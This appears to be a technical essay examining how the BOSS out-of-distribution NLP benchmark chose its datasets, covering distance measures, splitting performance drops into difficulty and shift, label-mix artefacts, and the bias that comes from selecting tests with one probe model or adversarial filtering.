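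Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no neural network. Let P and Q be the word frequencies of the two datasets and M their average, (P + Q)/2. The divergence is

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M),

with each sum running over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the frequencies are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when the datasets have no words in common. Kashyap and colleagues dropped very common words such as "the" and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. This simple count performed about as well as the best measures based on modern embeddings, and considerably better on sentiment.

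Cosine was the weakest of the measures, and Kashyap and colleagues call it an unreliable indicator of performance drop. Their finding doesn't transfer directly to BOSS, because they used a different embedding model and computed cosines from individual texts, without the correction for variety that centroids provide. But the finding does show that a designer can't assume, without testing, that a cosine between embeddings will track performance drops.

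Their five sentiment domains were also unusually well matched, since all were reviews (of clothing, baby products, books, cameras and films). Differences in subject account for more of the shift in such a collection than in BOSS, whose candidates also differ in labels, length and whether they were written to make a model fail. The correlation of 0.709 may therefore be close to the best a distance can achieve. If it is an ordinary linear correlation, it still leaves about half the variation in the drops unexplained.

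*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) applied the same Jensen-Shannon measure to seven tasks. For fine-tuned models, the measure's average rank correlation with the performance drop was 0.43 for sentiment, 0.02 for inference and −0.02 for question answering. The inference and question-answering models lost only 2.7 and 0.6 points on average, which left little for any measure to predict. For large language models given a few examples in the prompt, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.20 across the seven tasks, and the drops were again small.

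The sentiment correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.73 when the study measured the drop from the score of a model trained on the shifted dataset itself. This baseline removes much of the effect of one dataset being harder than another. The higher correlation suggests that distance is related to shift, but that differences in difficulty obscure the relation in the kind of drop that BOSS reports.

Pokharel and Agrawal compared four measures on 12 datasets, three for each of four tasks. The measures were cosine, Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and MAUVE, which groups texts by their embeddings and compares how often each dataset's texts fall into each group. They cut all the datasets for a task to the same size, fine-tuned BERT on each one, and tested it on that dataset's own test split and on the other two. Wasserstein distance was the most consistent, with a rank correlation in the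 expected direction for 10 of the 12 training datasets.

The design limits what this result can show. Each correlation is computed from three points, one of which is always the model's own test split, where it would normally do best. Each similarity is computed from 20 texts from each of the two sets compared. The measures also used different embeddings, so comparing them is partly a comparison of embedding models.

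Their full results allow a more revealing test, which separates two things a distance might do. It might recognise the training dataset's own test split as the closest of the three test sets. Or it might tell which of the other two, the shifted ones, will be harder for the model. Counted from their table, the four measures succeeded this often:

| Measure | Own test split is closest | More distant shifted set has the lower score |
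|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12, with 1 tie |
| MAUVE | 9 of 12, with 2 ties | 4 of 12 |
| Wasserstein distance | 8 of 12, with 1 tie | 7 of 12 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12, with 2 ties |
| Expected by chance | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

All four measures identify the model's own test split about twice as often as chance, but none is clearly better than a coin toss at ranking the shifted sets. If SST-2's labels were indeed reversed, correcting them would change each count in the last column by one. Each similarity is computed from so few texts that better sampling might improve the results, but on this evidence the measures mostly distinguish the same dataset from a different one.

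A distance computed only from texts is also the same for every model. Yet in the caption test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the older network's performance dropped far more than BERT Base's on the same pair of datasets.

This is a reason to include the model in the prediction, as *To Annotate or Not* (Elsahar and Gallé, 2019) does. It tests three families of methods for predicting performance drops without labelling any text from the new domain, using sentiment classification and sequence labelling tasks. The first measures how easily a classifier can tell the domains apart, much like PAD. The second uses the model's confidence in its answers on the new text. The third, reverse classification accuracy, uses the model to label the new text, trains a second model on those labels, and tests that model on the original data. If the first model's labels were poor, the second should do badly. The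 last two methods can respond to what a particular model finds difficult, which BOSS's similarity score can't do.

### Distance as a screen for near-duplicates

Yuan and colleagues measure the performance drop directly with the probe model, so they don't need distance to predict it. They introduced the similarity score to keep in-distribution test sets from being labeled as shifted. The score is better suited to this narrower purpose than to predicting the drop.

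If two large datasets come from the same distribution, their centroids will be nearly equal and their score will be close to 100. A score of 25 between two large datasets therefore shows that their texts differ. A high score is much weaker evidence that the distributions match, as the example of blunt and guarded reviews showed. Rejecting datasets with high scores will sometimes discard useful tests, but it will seldom admit a dataset from the training distribution, so it suits a designer who mainly wants to avoid disguised in-distribution tests.

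BOSS's scores follow this pattern at the top of the scale. DSC, whose reviews come from Amazon's own site, scores above 85, as do CrossNER and the three datasets derived from the training data they are compared with. In most of these cases, the dataset's description would have been enough to identify the similarity. The score is most useful where the description isn't enough, as with DynaSent and Yelp, which are similar despite their different source labels.

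The screen is less convincing in the middle of the scale, where BOSS used it to reject OLID at 76.20, NaturalQuestions at 73.50 and SNLI at 47.42. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so it is clearly not a second sample of MNLI. The score between two random halves of the training dataset, or between its training and test splits, would be a useful reference point, but BOSS's tables include neither. If the halves of SQuAD scored 99.9, for example, NaturalQuestions at 73.50 would clearly not be a near-duplicate.

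The centroid score also can't detect individual texts that appear in both datasets. If a tenth of a test set were copied from the training data, the two centroids might barely move closer together, but the model could answer those examples from memory. Finding the copies requires comparing each test text with its nearest training text. Yuan and colleagues already had the embeddings for that search, since they computed them to get the centroids.

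## Whether a fall in score shows a shift or a harder test

A model's score can drop on a shifted test set because that set is harder for any model, so a drop alone doesn't show that the model handles the shift badly. BOSS uses the drop to decide which datasets are challenging, but it compares scores on two different test sets, so the drop mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of a harder test. Other scores in the BOSS paper suggest that harder tests explain about half of the average drop in three of its five tasks. The drops on two of its datasets may have simpler causes. One dataset has contracts too long for the model to process, and the other has a test set that reverses the usual mix of labels.

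### Splitting the drop in two

Write A→B for the score of a model trained on dataset A and tested on dataset B. The performance drop from A to B is (A→A) − (A→B). Adding and subtracting B→B, the score of a model trained on the shifted dataset itself, splits it in two:

(A→A) − (A→B) = [(A→A) − (B→B)] + [(B→B) − (A→B)].

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on the dataset it was trained on, so it measures how much harder B is than A. The second compares two models on the same test, so it measures how much the score drops when a model is trained on A instead of B.

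*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* calls the whole drop the source drop, the first bracket the in-domain difference, and the second bracket the target drop. It illustrates them with three domains, A, B and C. A model trained and tested on the same domain scores 90 on A, 80 on B and 70 on C. The model trained on A scores 75 on both B and C, and the model trained on C scores 85 on both A and B.

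| Shift | Reference score | Shifted score | Score when trained on the shifted dataset | Source drop | In-domain difference | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| C to A | 70 | 85 | 90 | −15 | −20 | 5 |
| C to B | 70 | 85 | 80 | −15 | −10 | −5 |

The model trained on A loses 15 points on both B and C. A third of the drop on B is a loss in transfer, but none of the drop on C is, since the model scores higher there than a model trained on C.

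The shift from C to A shows the opposite error. The score rises by 15 points, so the model looks robust, but training on A would have added another 5. Some candidates that BOSS rejected as too easy may involve a similar loss. The Amazon model scored 92.69 on IMDb, above its reference score. If a model trained on IMDb would score, say, 96, the Amazon model is losing more than 3 points in transfer.

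The target drop also reflects things other than robustness. A model trained on HANS could learn the templates behind its sentences and score close to 100, which would greatly inflate every other model's target drop. Differences in labelling rules also add to the target drop, because only the model trained on the shifted dataset learns that dataset's rules. Random labelling errors mostly add to the in-domain difference, since they lower both models' scores.

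The amount of training data can also affect scores. In BOSS, SST has only 4,004 training examples, compared with Amazon's 30,000. A model trained on SST might score poorly for lack of data, which would make SST look harder than it is.

### How often a harder test explains the drop

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* avoids this last problem by giving every domain in a task the same amount of labelled data. It covers seven tasks, 21 models and more than 14,000 shifts. Its domains are natural, such as genres within MNLI or Wikipedia topics within SQuAD, and each is used for both training and testing.

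For fine-tuned models, the rank correlation between the in-domain difference and the source drop was 0.91 for inference and 0.86 for question answering. A model's score on a new domain also tracked the score of a model trained on that domain far more closely than it tracked the reference score. The study concludes that a harder domain often explains a large source drop, and that research based on deliberately difficult test sets has made models look less robust than they are.

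Part of that correlation is built in, because the source drop includes the in-domain difference. If models lose almost nothing in transfer, the source drop has to follow the in-domain difference, and the average losses for inference and question answering were small. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, where a model judges opinions about particular features of a product, the average loss was 23 points, and the in-domain difference explained only 27% of the variation in source drops. For ordinary sentiment analysis, it explained 34%. The finding is therefore strongest where models lose little in transfer, and BOSS's drops of 40 or 50 points could still come largely from the shift.

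Testing in both directions is a further safeguard because differences in in-domain scores cancel out. If C is 20 points harder than A, the difference is +20 in one direction and −20 in the other, so over all pairs the average source drop equals the average target drop. BOSS tests each task in one direction only, and its selection favors test sets with low scores, so these differences don't cancel.

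### The controls in WILDS

Before BOSS, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) described this problem in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, including medical scans from new hospitals and product reviews by new users. They argue that the reference score should come from a model trained on the shifted distribution, so that both scores use the same test. In one dataset, the task is to find heads of wheat in photographs, with training images from Europe and test images from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so a model might do worse on a dense region even if all its training photographs came from there.

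The ideal control is to train a second model only on the shifted distribution, with as much data as the first model had. Koh and colleagues couldn't do this for any of the ten datasets because most of the data came from the training distribution. For four datasets, they instead trained the second model on a mixture of both distributions and tested it on the shifted one. On the wheat dataset, the mixture raised the score by 13.7 points, from 49.6 to 63.3, and a harder test can't explain that difference.

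A model trained on the mixture has to fit two distributions and may do slightly worse on each, which would understate the gap. But its results also show that a single model can do well on both. Koh and colleagues wanted every dataset in the collection to be solvable, because nobody can expect a model to cope with arbitrary shifts.

WILDS is a weaker example for text. Its toxicity and review datasets contain many small groups, and the reference score is the overall average. The toxicity model scored 92.2% on average and 56.0% on the worst-scoring demographic group. That 36.2-point gap is the widest in the collection, but the comparison doesn't control for difficulty, and comments about some groups may be harder to judge.

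### What the two suites leave out

BOSS and GLUE-X both report how far scores fall from the source test set to the shifted ones. Only GLUE-X includes a human baseline, which is a partial control because a test set on which people also score badly is probably hard or inconsistently labelled.

In one case, GLUE-X also happens to report scores for models trained on the shifted set itself, because it uses MRPC and QQP as shifted sets for each other. ELECTRA-large scored 92.60 on MRPC after training on MRPC, and 89.84 on QQP after training on QQP. If the two scores use the same measure, the in-domain difference is only 2.76 points. The MRPC model lost an average of 22.64 points on QQP and the tweets, so unless the tweets are far harder than MRPC and QQP, most of its loss comes from the shift. However, QQP's much larger training set may have raised the QQP model's score and hidden some of the test's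 difficulty.

For BOSS, a rough estimate of difficulty is possible from scores that Yuan and colleagues published for another purpose. They gave two OpenAI language models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, written instructions for each task without any examples. Neither model had been fine-tuned for the comparison on Amazon, MNLI or SQuAD, so it had less reason to favour those datasets. If it still did worse on a shifted set, that set is probably harder. The table compares the drops of the fine-tuned models with the gaps in these models' scores:

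| Training dataset and shifted dataset | Drop, fine-tuned model | Gap, text-davinci-003 | Gap, gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, DynaSent | 43.56 | 12.83 | 11.17 |
| Amazon, SemEval | 41.04 | 16.06 | 17.30 |
| Amazon, SST | 15.78 | 5.79 | 8.59 |
| MNLI, ANLI | 53.21 | 21.30 | 21.94 |
| MNLI, ContractNLI | 52.34 | 32.34 | 17.96 |
| MNLI, WANLI | 26.08 | 17.50 | 19.83 |
| SQuAD, AdvQA | 41.95 | 28.18 | 30.72 |
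| SQuAD, NewsQA | 29.37 | 28.90 | 33.53 |
| SQuAD, SearchQA | 55.67 | 19.94 | 16.83 |
| Average | 39.9 | 20.3 | 19.8 |

On this estimate, about half of the average drop comes from harder tests, but the share varies widely. Difficulty could explain all of NewsQA's drop. DynaSent's gap is less than a third of its drop, so the Amazon model seems to lose much more there than a more general model does. SearchQA looks much the same.

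These figures are only a guide. The two models' pretraining text may have included MNLI or SQuAD, which would make those datasets look too easy and the shifted sets too hard. Neither model learned any dataset's labelling rules, so an unusual rule counts as difficulty. A 20-point gap for a model that starts at 70 also isn't strictly comparable to the same gap for one that starts at 90. Finally, the two models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

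Yuan and colleagues also report scores with a few worked examples in the prompt, taken from either the training dataset or the shifted dataset's training split. These scores come closer to measuring a true target drop. With MNLI examples, text-davinci-003 scored 71.21 on MNLI and 50.88 on ANLI, a source drop of 20.33 points. With ANLI examples, it scored 49.91 on ANLI, 0.97 points lower than with MNLI examples, so the target drop was −0.97. For AdvQA, the source drop was 24.75 points and the target drop was 0.32.

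Over the ten shifted sets with both scores, the average target drop was −1.0 points for text-davinci-003 and 1.1 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The largest was 6.26 points, for gpt-3.5-turbo on NewsQA. These results show that ANLI and AdvQA were hard for a model of that period whichever examples it saw. They do not show how much a fine-tuned model would gain from training on those sets, because a model learns far less from a few examples than from full training.

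### Contracts the model may not have read

The 52.34-point drop on ContractNLI is one of the largest in BOSS. Its contracts average about 1,700 words. Yuan and colleagues don't give the maximum input length for their T5 models, but a common setting, 512 tokens, would leave out more than three quarters of an average contract.

The order of the prompt could make this worse. The template for T5 puts the contract first, then the hypothesis, then the question of whether the contract entails the hypothesis. If the program cut off the end of the prompt, the model would not have received the hypothesis or the question.

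Two models that answered without any examples, T0-3B and T5-3B, both scored exactly 46.29 on ContractNLI, though their scores differed on MNLI (44.50 and 35.44), ANLI and WANLI. The most likely explanation is that both gave the same single answer to every ContractNLI question, and that this answer was right for 968 of the 2,091 questions. A count of the labels would confirm or refute this.

If it's correct, a program that ignores the contract and always gives the same answer scores 46.29, higher than the fine-tuned model's 37.06. A method that makes a model worse could then appear to make it more robust. EDA, which trains on scrambled copies of the texts, cut the model's MNLI score from 89.40 to 65.57 but raised its ContractNLI score from 37.06 to 46.25. This apparent 9-point gain in robustness leaves the model 0.04 points below the program that always gives the same answer.

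LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, scored 68.18 on ContractNLI with no examples, the highest ContractNLI score in the paper. That score is also hard to explain, because the model's 32.81 on MNLI is no better than guessing among three labels.

The contracts are difficult for other reasons too. Koreeda and Manning (2021) report in *ContractNLI* that negation by exception, as in a clause that forbids all disclosure except to employees, contributes to the difficulty. They still saw much room for improvement, and their own system needed a special way of dividing long documents.

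A T5 model trained on *ContractNLI* with the same input limit would be a useful target-trained reference here. It would miss the same text, so its score would probably be low too, and the effect of the missing text would count toward the in-domain difference instead of the target drop. Testing on shorter inputs would separate the effect of length from that of legal language more directly. One version of *ContractNLI* on Hugging Face includes only the part of each contract that bears on the hypothesis. If an MNLI model did well on that version, contract length would explain most of the original drop.

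### AdvCivil and a reversed mix of labels

In toxicity detection, the suspicious results pair a very low score on one dataset with a high score on the other. Without examples, T0-3B scored 10.60 on Civil Comments and 80.92 on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, with Civil Comments examples in its prompt, scored 89.70 on Civil Comments and 20.17 on AdvCivil. The task has two labels, so a score of 10.60 is far below what guessing would give.

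If T0-3B called almost every comment toxic and LLaMA-7B called almost every comment benign, their scores on each dataset should add up to about 100, since one model would be right wherever the other was wrong. The sums are 100.30 for Civil Comments and 101.09 for AdvCivil, so the individual scores suggest that about 10% of the Civil Comments test set is toxic, compared with about 80% of AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues don't report AdvCivil's label counts, but they probably didn't balance it, because they list it among the datasets that needed no processing.

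A reversal would also make sense because AdvCivil was meant to imitate malicious users, who have more reason to disguise a toxic comment as harmless than to make a harmless one look toxic.

With such a reversal, a model's accuracy can drop even if it recognises toxic and benign comments at the same rates as before. A model that recognises 70% of toxic comments and 90% of benign ones has an accuracy of 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 90 = 88% when 10% of the comments are toxic. When 80% are toxic, its accuracy is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 = 74%. This 14-point drop occurs without any errors caused by typos or distracting sentences. The probe model's accuracy dropped by 29.68 points on AdvCivil, and the label mix could explain a large part of that, depending on how well the model recognises each class.

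The mix may also explain an odd result that Yuan and colleagues treat as an exception. They compared many versions of their models and found that those scoring higher on Civil Comments scored lower on AdvCivil, with the points falling along two straight lines. They suggest that the models that did better on Civil Comments relied more on superficial cues, which the attack had removed.

A reversed label mix produces such a line without any cues. Imagine models that ignore the text and call a share q of all comments toxic. With the proportions above, their accuracies are

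Civil Comments: 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

AdvCivil: 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.

As q falls from 1 to 0, the score on Civil Comments rises from 10% to 90% and the score on AdvCivil falls from 80% to 20%. The paper's plot covers almost exactly these ranges. Real models use the text, so this can't fully explain their scores, but a model that only became less likely to predict "toxic" would move along a similar line.

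A change in the mix of labels is a real distribution shift, and a company that moderates comments may well face one, but AdvCivil is in the suite to test typos and distracting sentences. A target-trained reference wouldn't separate the effect of the label mix from the effect of the typos and distracting sentences, because a model trained on AdvCivil would learn that most of its comments are toxic, and the benefit would count towards the target drop. AdvCivil also has no training split. Reporting accuracy separately for toxic and benign comments would be simpler and need no new training.

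### What counts as neutral

The drops in sentiment scores depend partly on the neutral class. IMDb and DSC have no neutral class, which probably makes them easier for the Amazon model, but the model can still predict "neutral" on them, and those predictions are always wrong.

The neutral class means something slightly different in DynaSent than in Amazon. Amazon's neutral reviews are those with three stars, and many of them mix praise with complaints. DynaSent consists of single sentences, averaging about 14 words, labelled with the help of human annotators. A sentence such as "I ordered it on Tuesday" is neutral because it expresses no opinion, and a model trained on Amazon reviews has probably seen few three-star reviews like it.

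This difference could have a large but limited effect on the score. If a third of DynaSent's test examples are neutral and the Amazon model got every one of them wrong, its score would drop by 33 points. It would still have to misclassify about 29% of the positive and negative sentences to score 47.38. Some of those errors could also involve the neutral class, if the model labels mildly critical sentences as neutral. A table of which labels the model confuses would show how many errors involve the neutral class, but the BOSS paper doesn't include one.

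Different meanings of "neutral" are one plausible cause of the Amazon model's poor score on DynaSent, along with short texts and deliberately tricky wording. With instructions alone, text-davinci-003 scored 70.09 on DynaSent, nearly 23 points above the Amazon model. DynaSent was therefore not too hard for the models of 2023, and much of the Amazon model's failure must come from what it did or didn't learn from Amazon.

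### Keeping the test items the same

Another way to control for difficulty is to rewrite a test set instead of replacing it. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* with AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics. They had the test articles rewritten in the style of social media posts. Both versions have the same stories and labels, so a drop in score can't come from a change in either, but it can still come from information lost in the rewriting. The rewritten posts may also not resemble real social media posts.

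In the paper's main experiment, a language model rewrites each shifted text to look more like the training data, and a classifier averages its predictions over the original and several rewritten versions. This raised BERT's accuracy by an average of 5.12 points on BOSS's three shifted sentiment sets and 7.18 on its three toxicity sets. If unfamiliar style caused most of the drops, a good rewriter should recover more than that. The evidence is indirect, however, because rewriting can blur a text's sentiment, and averaging several predictions can help even without a shift. BERT also gained 2.99 points on Civil Comments itself.

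For their sentiment and toxicity tests, O'Brien and colleagues kept BOSS's selection and treated the challenging sets on which the trained model struggles as out-of-distribution. They state that they didn't investigate what makes these sets challenging. They also write that BOSS chose the toxicity sets for their low cosine similarity to Civil Comments, but one of those sets, AdvCivil, has a similarity of 95.17. Once a suite labels a dataset as shifted, later users can easily attribute a drop in score on it to semantic distance.

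### Hard enough to last

Yuan and colleagues answer the complaint that their tests are merely hard by saying they prefer challenging shifts so that the benchmark "stands the test of time". Models improve quickly, and a test they already do well on soon stops distinguishing between them. For the same reason, Yuan and colleagues left out sentiment datasets from before the 2010s, which they considered largely solved.

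This is a good reason to include hard datasets, but it doesn't make the drop in score on them a measure of robustness. A benchmark can last because it is difficult for every model, including one trained on data from that benchmark, in which case it measures general ability at the task. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* similarly argues that deliberately difficult sets are useful for diagnosis but misleading about how severe the problem is in ordinary use.

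The distinction also affects what BOSS can show about methods for improving robustness. Suppose a model drops 40 points, 30 of them because the test is harder. A method that removed all of the loss from the shift would gain only 10 points, and one that removed a fifth of it would gain 2, which is easy to mistake for noise. None of the five methods in BOSS clearly beat plain fine-tuning. The methods may be weak, or the loss they could recover on some of the sets may have been much smaller than the full drop.

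Designers can keep hard tests and still find out whether a fall in score comes from shift or difficulty. In BOSS, 12 of the 15 shifted datasets come with training splits. Of the other three, Implicit Hate and E-NER each have more than 10,000 examples, enough to set some aside for training. Fine-tuning the same model on each of these 14 datasets, with equal amounts of data where possible, would give a target drop for every shifted dataset except AdvCivil.

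## What selecting by one model's failures does to a benchmark

Choosing test sets by one model's low scores makes a benchmark harder for all models, but most of all for that model and others like it. BOSS uses a T5 model's scores to select datasets that are difficult enough, then uses the same model as the baseline for comparing methods and models. A T5 model of another size would probably have led to the same suite, but comparisons between T5 and other kinds of model are less fair. The same problem affects individual examples in four of BOSS's shifted datasets, which were written, altered or picked to make a model fail.

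### How selection lowers a model's rank

Suppose two models, A and B, are equally good on average over six candidate datasets but find different ones difficult:

| Candidate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 45 | 55 |
| Contracts | 55 | 70 |
| News | 60 | 75 |
| Quiz questions | 75 | 50 |
| Letters | 80 | 65 |
| Film reviews | 85 | 85 |
| Average of all six | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Average of A's three lowest | 53.3 | 66.7 |
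| Average of B's three lowest | 66.7 | 56.7 |

A designer who uses model A as the probe keeps tweets, contracts and news, and model B then leads by 13.3 points. If the designer uses B as the probe instead, A leads by 10 points.

Real models' scores are more correlated than this. Suppose each model's score on a dataset is 70 plus a random part shared by both models, with a standard deviation of 12, and a random part of its own, with a standard deviation of 9. Each model's scores then have a standard deviation of √(12² + 9²) = 15. The designer draws seven candidate datasets and keeps the three on which model A scores lowest.

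If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest three of seven lie on average 0.82 standard deviations below the mean, so A averages 70 − 0.82 × 15 = 57.7 on them. The part of the scores that A and B share accounts for 144/225, or 64%, of the variance, so B falls only 64% as far, to 62.1. The selection puts A 4.4 points behind B, although the two models are equally good. Larger test sets wouldn't close this gap, because it comes from real differences in what is difficult for each model.

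### The probe model as a competitor

Yuan and colleagues used probe scores to choose BOSS's 15 shifted datasets, and the same scores, to the second decimal, appear for plain fine-tuning in their comparison of methods. If one of those scores was low partly because of an unlucky training run, the baseline kept that low score while the other methods had fresh runs. This bias favours the other methods, so it can't explain why none of them clearly beat plain fine-tuning.

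The methods in that comparison also start from the same pretrained model, so they should share many of its weaknesses. The selection matters more when BOSS compares its fine-tuned models with other kinds of models. When given a few examples from the training dataset in its prompt, text-davinci-003 scores lower than the fine-tuned models on all five training datasets but higher on 9 of the 15 shifted ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that large language models used this way should be preferred for out-of-distribution text.

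But text-davinci-003's scores weren't used to choose the datasets. That model beats the T5 model by 27.5 points on DynaSent, which is in the suite partly because the T5 model did badly on it. The T5 model scored 92.69 on IMDb and 89.25 on Yelp, which were both rejected for BOSS, and the paper doesn't report text-davinci-003's scores on either. Text-davinci-003 scored 84.60 on Amazon, which suggests that the T5 model might well beat it on IMDb and Yelp.

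The margins between kept and rejected datasets show how much another probe would have to differ to change the suite. If the decisions about text source and similarity stay as they were, the probe's scores mattered in these five choices:

| Task | Kept | Rejected | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | SST (75.16) | IMDb (92.69) | 17.53 |
| Toxicity detection | Implicit Hate (63.77) | HSOL (75.98) | 12.21 |
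| Toxicity detection | ToxiGen (68.83) | Hate Speech (80.43) | 11.60 |
| Inference | WANLI (63.32) | DocNLI (75.67) | 12.35 |
| Question answering | NewsQA (63.77) | SQuAD Shifts (89.02) | 25.25 |

The fine-tuned T5-3B scores within 3 points of the probe on all five kept datasets. Reversing even the closest of these choices would require it to score about 10 points below the probe on a rejected dataset, which is unlikely for a larger model of the same family.

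A very different model could reverse them. The probe's scores on SST and DynaSent differ by 27.8 points, but text-davinci-003's differ by only 2.4. This difference between the models is larger than most of the margins in the table.

### Writing examples that a model gets wrong

Even a difficult dataset usually contains many examples that the probe gets right. Adversarial construction is more selective because it targets individual examples that a model gets wrong. BOSS has one adversarial dataset for each task except entity recognition.

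*Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, an inference dataset meant to stay useful as a benchmark for longer. A writer receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model will misjudge. Other people check the examples that fool the model. After each round, the researchers train a new model and set aside a new test set.

*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the writers had to fool BERT-Large in the first round and a group of RoBERTa-Large models in the second and third. BOSS merges the three rounds.

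AdversarialQA, which BOSS calls AdvQA, follows a similar procedure with Wikipedia passages like SQuAD's. A person writes a question and marks the answer in the passage. The model counts as fooled if its answer shares too few words with the marked one. The researchers collected questions separately against BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and BiDAF, an older question-answering model, and BOSS merges the three sets.

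DynaSent combines difficult sentences collected from existing text with sentences people wrote to fool a model. Some writers edited a real sentence from a product or service review, while others wrote from scratch. The edited sentences were more varied. This use of reviews supports the earlier explanation of why DynaSent is so similar to Yelp.

A program altered the comments in AdvCivil, and annotators only checked the results. The comments average 71 words, compared with 51 in the Civil Comments test set, which is consistent with the distracting sentences the program added. The paper's description of AdvCivil doesn't name the model the attack targeted, so it is hard to know which models the dataset puts at a disadvantage.

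### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Yuan and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl's *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) in support of challenging shifts. The citation is only partly apt. Bowman and Dahl want test sets that are much harder, much larger or both, but they object to adversarially constructed, out-of-distribution ones, and write that the trend towards them "ultimately only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure".

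"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark, partly because it rewards models that are "different without being better". Suppose model A gets 100 of 1,000 examples wrong, and a designer keeps only those 100. Model B also gets 100 of the original examples wrong, but only 40 of them are among those the designer kept. On the new test, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, although both scored 90% on the original, because the designer discarded the other 60 examples that B got wrong.

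They also warn that this kind of filtering can remove whole skills from a test if the filtering model has already mastered them. Nobody would then notice if a new model lacked those skills.

This second objection also applies to BOSS's selection of whole datasets. BOSS has no restaurant reviews, partly because the Amazon model did well on Yelp. A method that made the model worse on restaurant reviews but better on tweets would look like an improvement. The reference score on Amazon gives some protection, because a method that badly damaged the model would probably lower that score too.

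Bowman and Dahl's own remedy is to build better test sets from the same distribution as the training data, with more reliable labels and more examples. Such test sets would make the reference scores more trustworthy, but they couldn't replace BOSS because they wouldn't show how a model trained on product reviews handles tweets.

### What happens to the model that does the filtering

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested whether filtering puts the filtering model at a disadvantage. They used 18 pretrained models and four datasets: MNLI, SNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions that need common sense. For each model and dataset, the procedure was roughly this:

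1. Fine-tune the model on a small part of the training data, such as 10% for MNLI.
2. Use it to turn every training and test example into an embedding.
3. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of the training embeddings.
4. Remove the test examples that a large enough share of the classifiers get right.
5. Repeat until a round removes few further examples.

They then fine-tuned each of the 18 models on the full training data, tested it on every reduced test set, and averaged the results over several runs.

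Filtering with stronger models generally lowered every model's scores. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Random guessing would get about 33%.

Filtering hurt the model used to do it most. When a model was tested on data filtered with the same pretrained model, it dropped several places in the ranking, except for some weak models already at or near the bottom. None rose. This happened even though the filtering and tested models were fine-tuned separately, so the disadvantage extends to other models built on the same pretrained model.

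The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues point out that this may be mostly noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few examples can change the ranking.

BOSS shows a similar problem on ANLI, where plain fine-tuning scores 36.19. The text-swapping method EDA lowers the model's MNLI score by almost 24 points but its ANLI score by only 1.69. All six training methods score between 34.50 and 36.53 on ANLI. With 3,200 test examples, chance can move a score by about 1.7 points either way, so ANLI can barely distinguish these methods. The fine-tuned T5-3B scores 45.97, so ANLI does separate stronger models.

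Filtering also favours examples whose labels are doubtful. Five people had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and the stronger the filtering model, the less those people agreed on the examples that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl note that people can honestly disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". A model can fail on such an example just by disagreeing with the majority.

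Phang and colleagues also tested models on ANLI and AdversarialQA. On ANLI's second and third rounds, most models scored at about chance, but RoBERTa-Large, which the example writers had tried to fool, scored clearly below chance. On AdversarialQA, the models used to build the dataset were at only a slight disadvantage. This evidence is weaker than the filtering results because only two of the 18 models were used to build these datasets.

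The results suggest that a researcher who ranks RoBERTa against T5 on BOSS will underrate RoBERTa on ANLI. They don't show that ANLI and AdversarialQA are unfair to T5, BOSS's baseline, because the study did not include T5 and neither dataset was built with it.

### The case for moving targets

BOSS's designers preferred difficult tests because easy ones soon stop being useful. Kiela and colleagues go further with Dynabench, their web platform, which collects new examples in rounds, each round against the best models available. They argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance if people are to rely on a model in critical systems.

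Easy tests also need far more examples to detect an improvement. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, still had to exclude four because they left too little room to separate the models.

Kiela and colleagues accept that a dataset might depend too much on the model in the loop, and suggest using several models with different architectures. They add that ANLI results don't differ dramatically between models, so the problem may not be serious yet. Phang and colleagues' result for RoBERTa-Large is evidence against this. The several models used together in ANLI's later rounds were all versions of RoBERTa-Large, so they probably shared many weaknesses. For the fourth round, Kiela and colleagues switched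 to two different architectures.

They also concede that they can't account for future models directly. They assume that a group of models with different architectures is a reasonable approximation if the models are good enough at the task, though they have no guarantee of this. They recommend testing on all rounds as well as on good static datasets. If one round exploits a weakness specific to one model, later rounds against other models can offset that bias.

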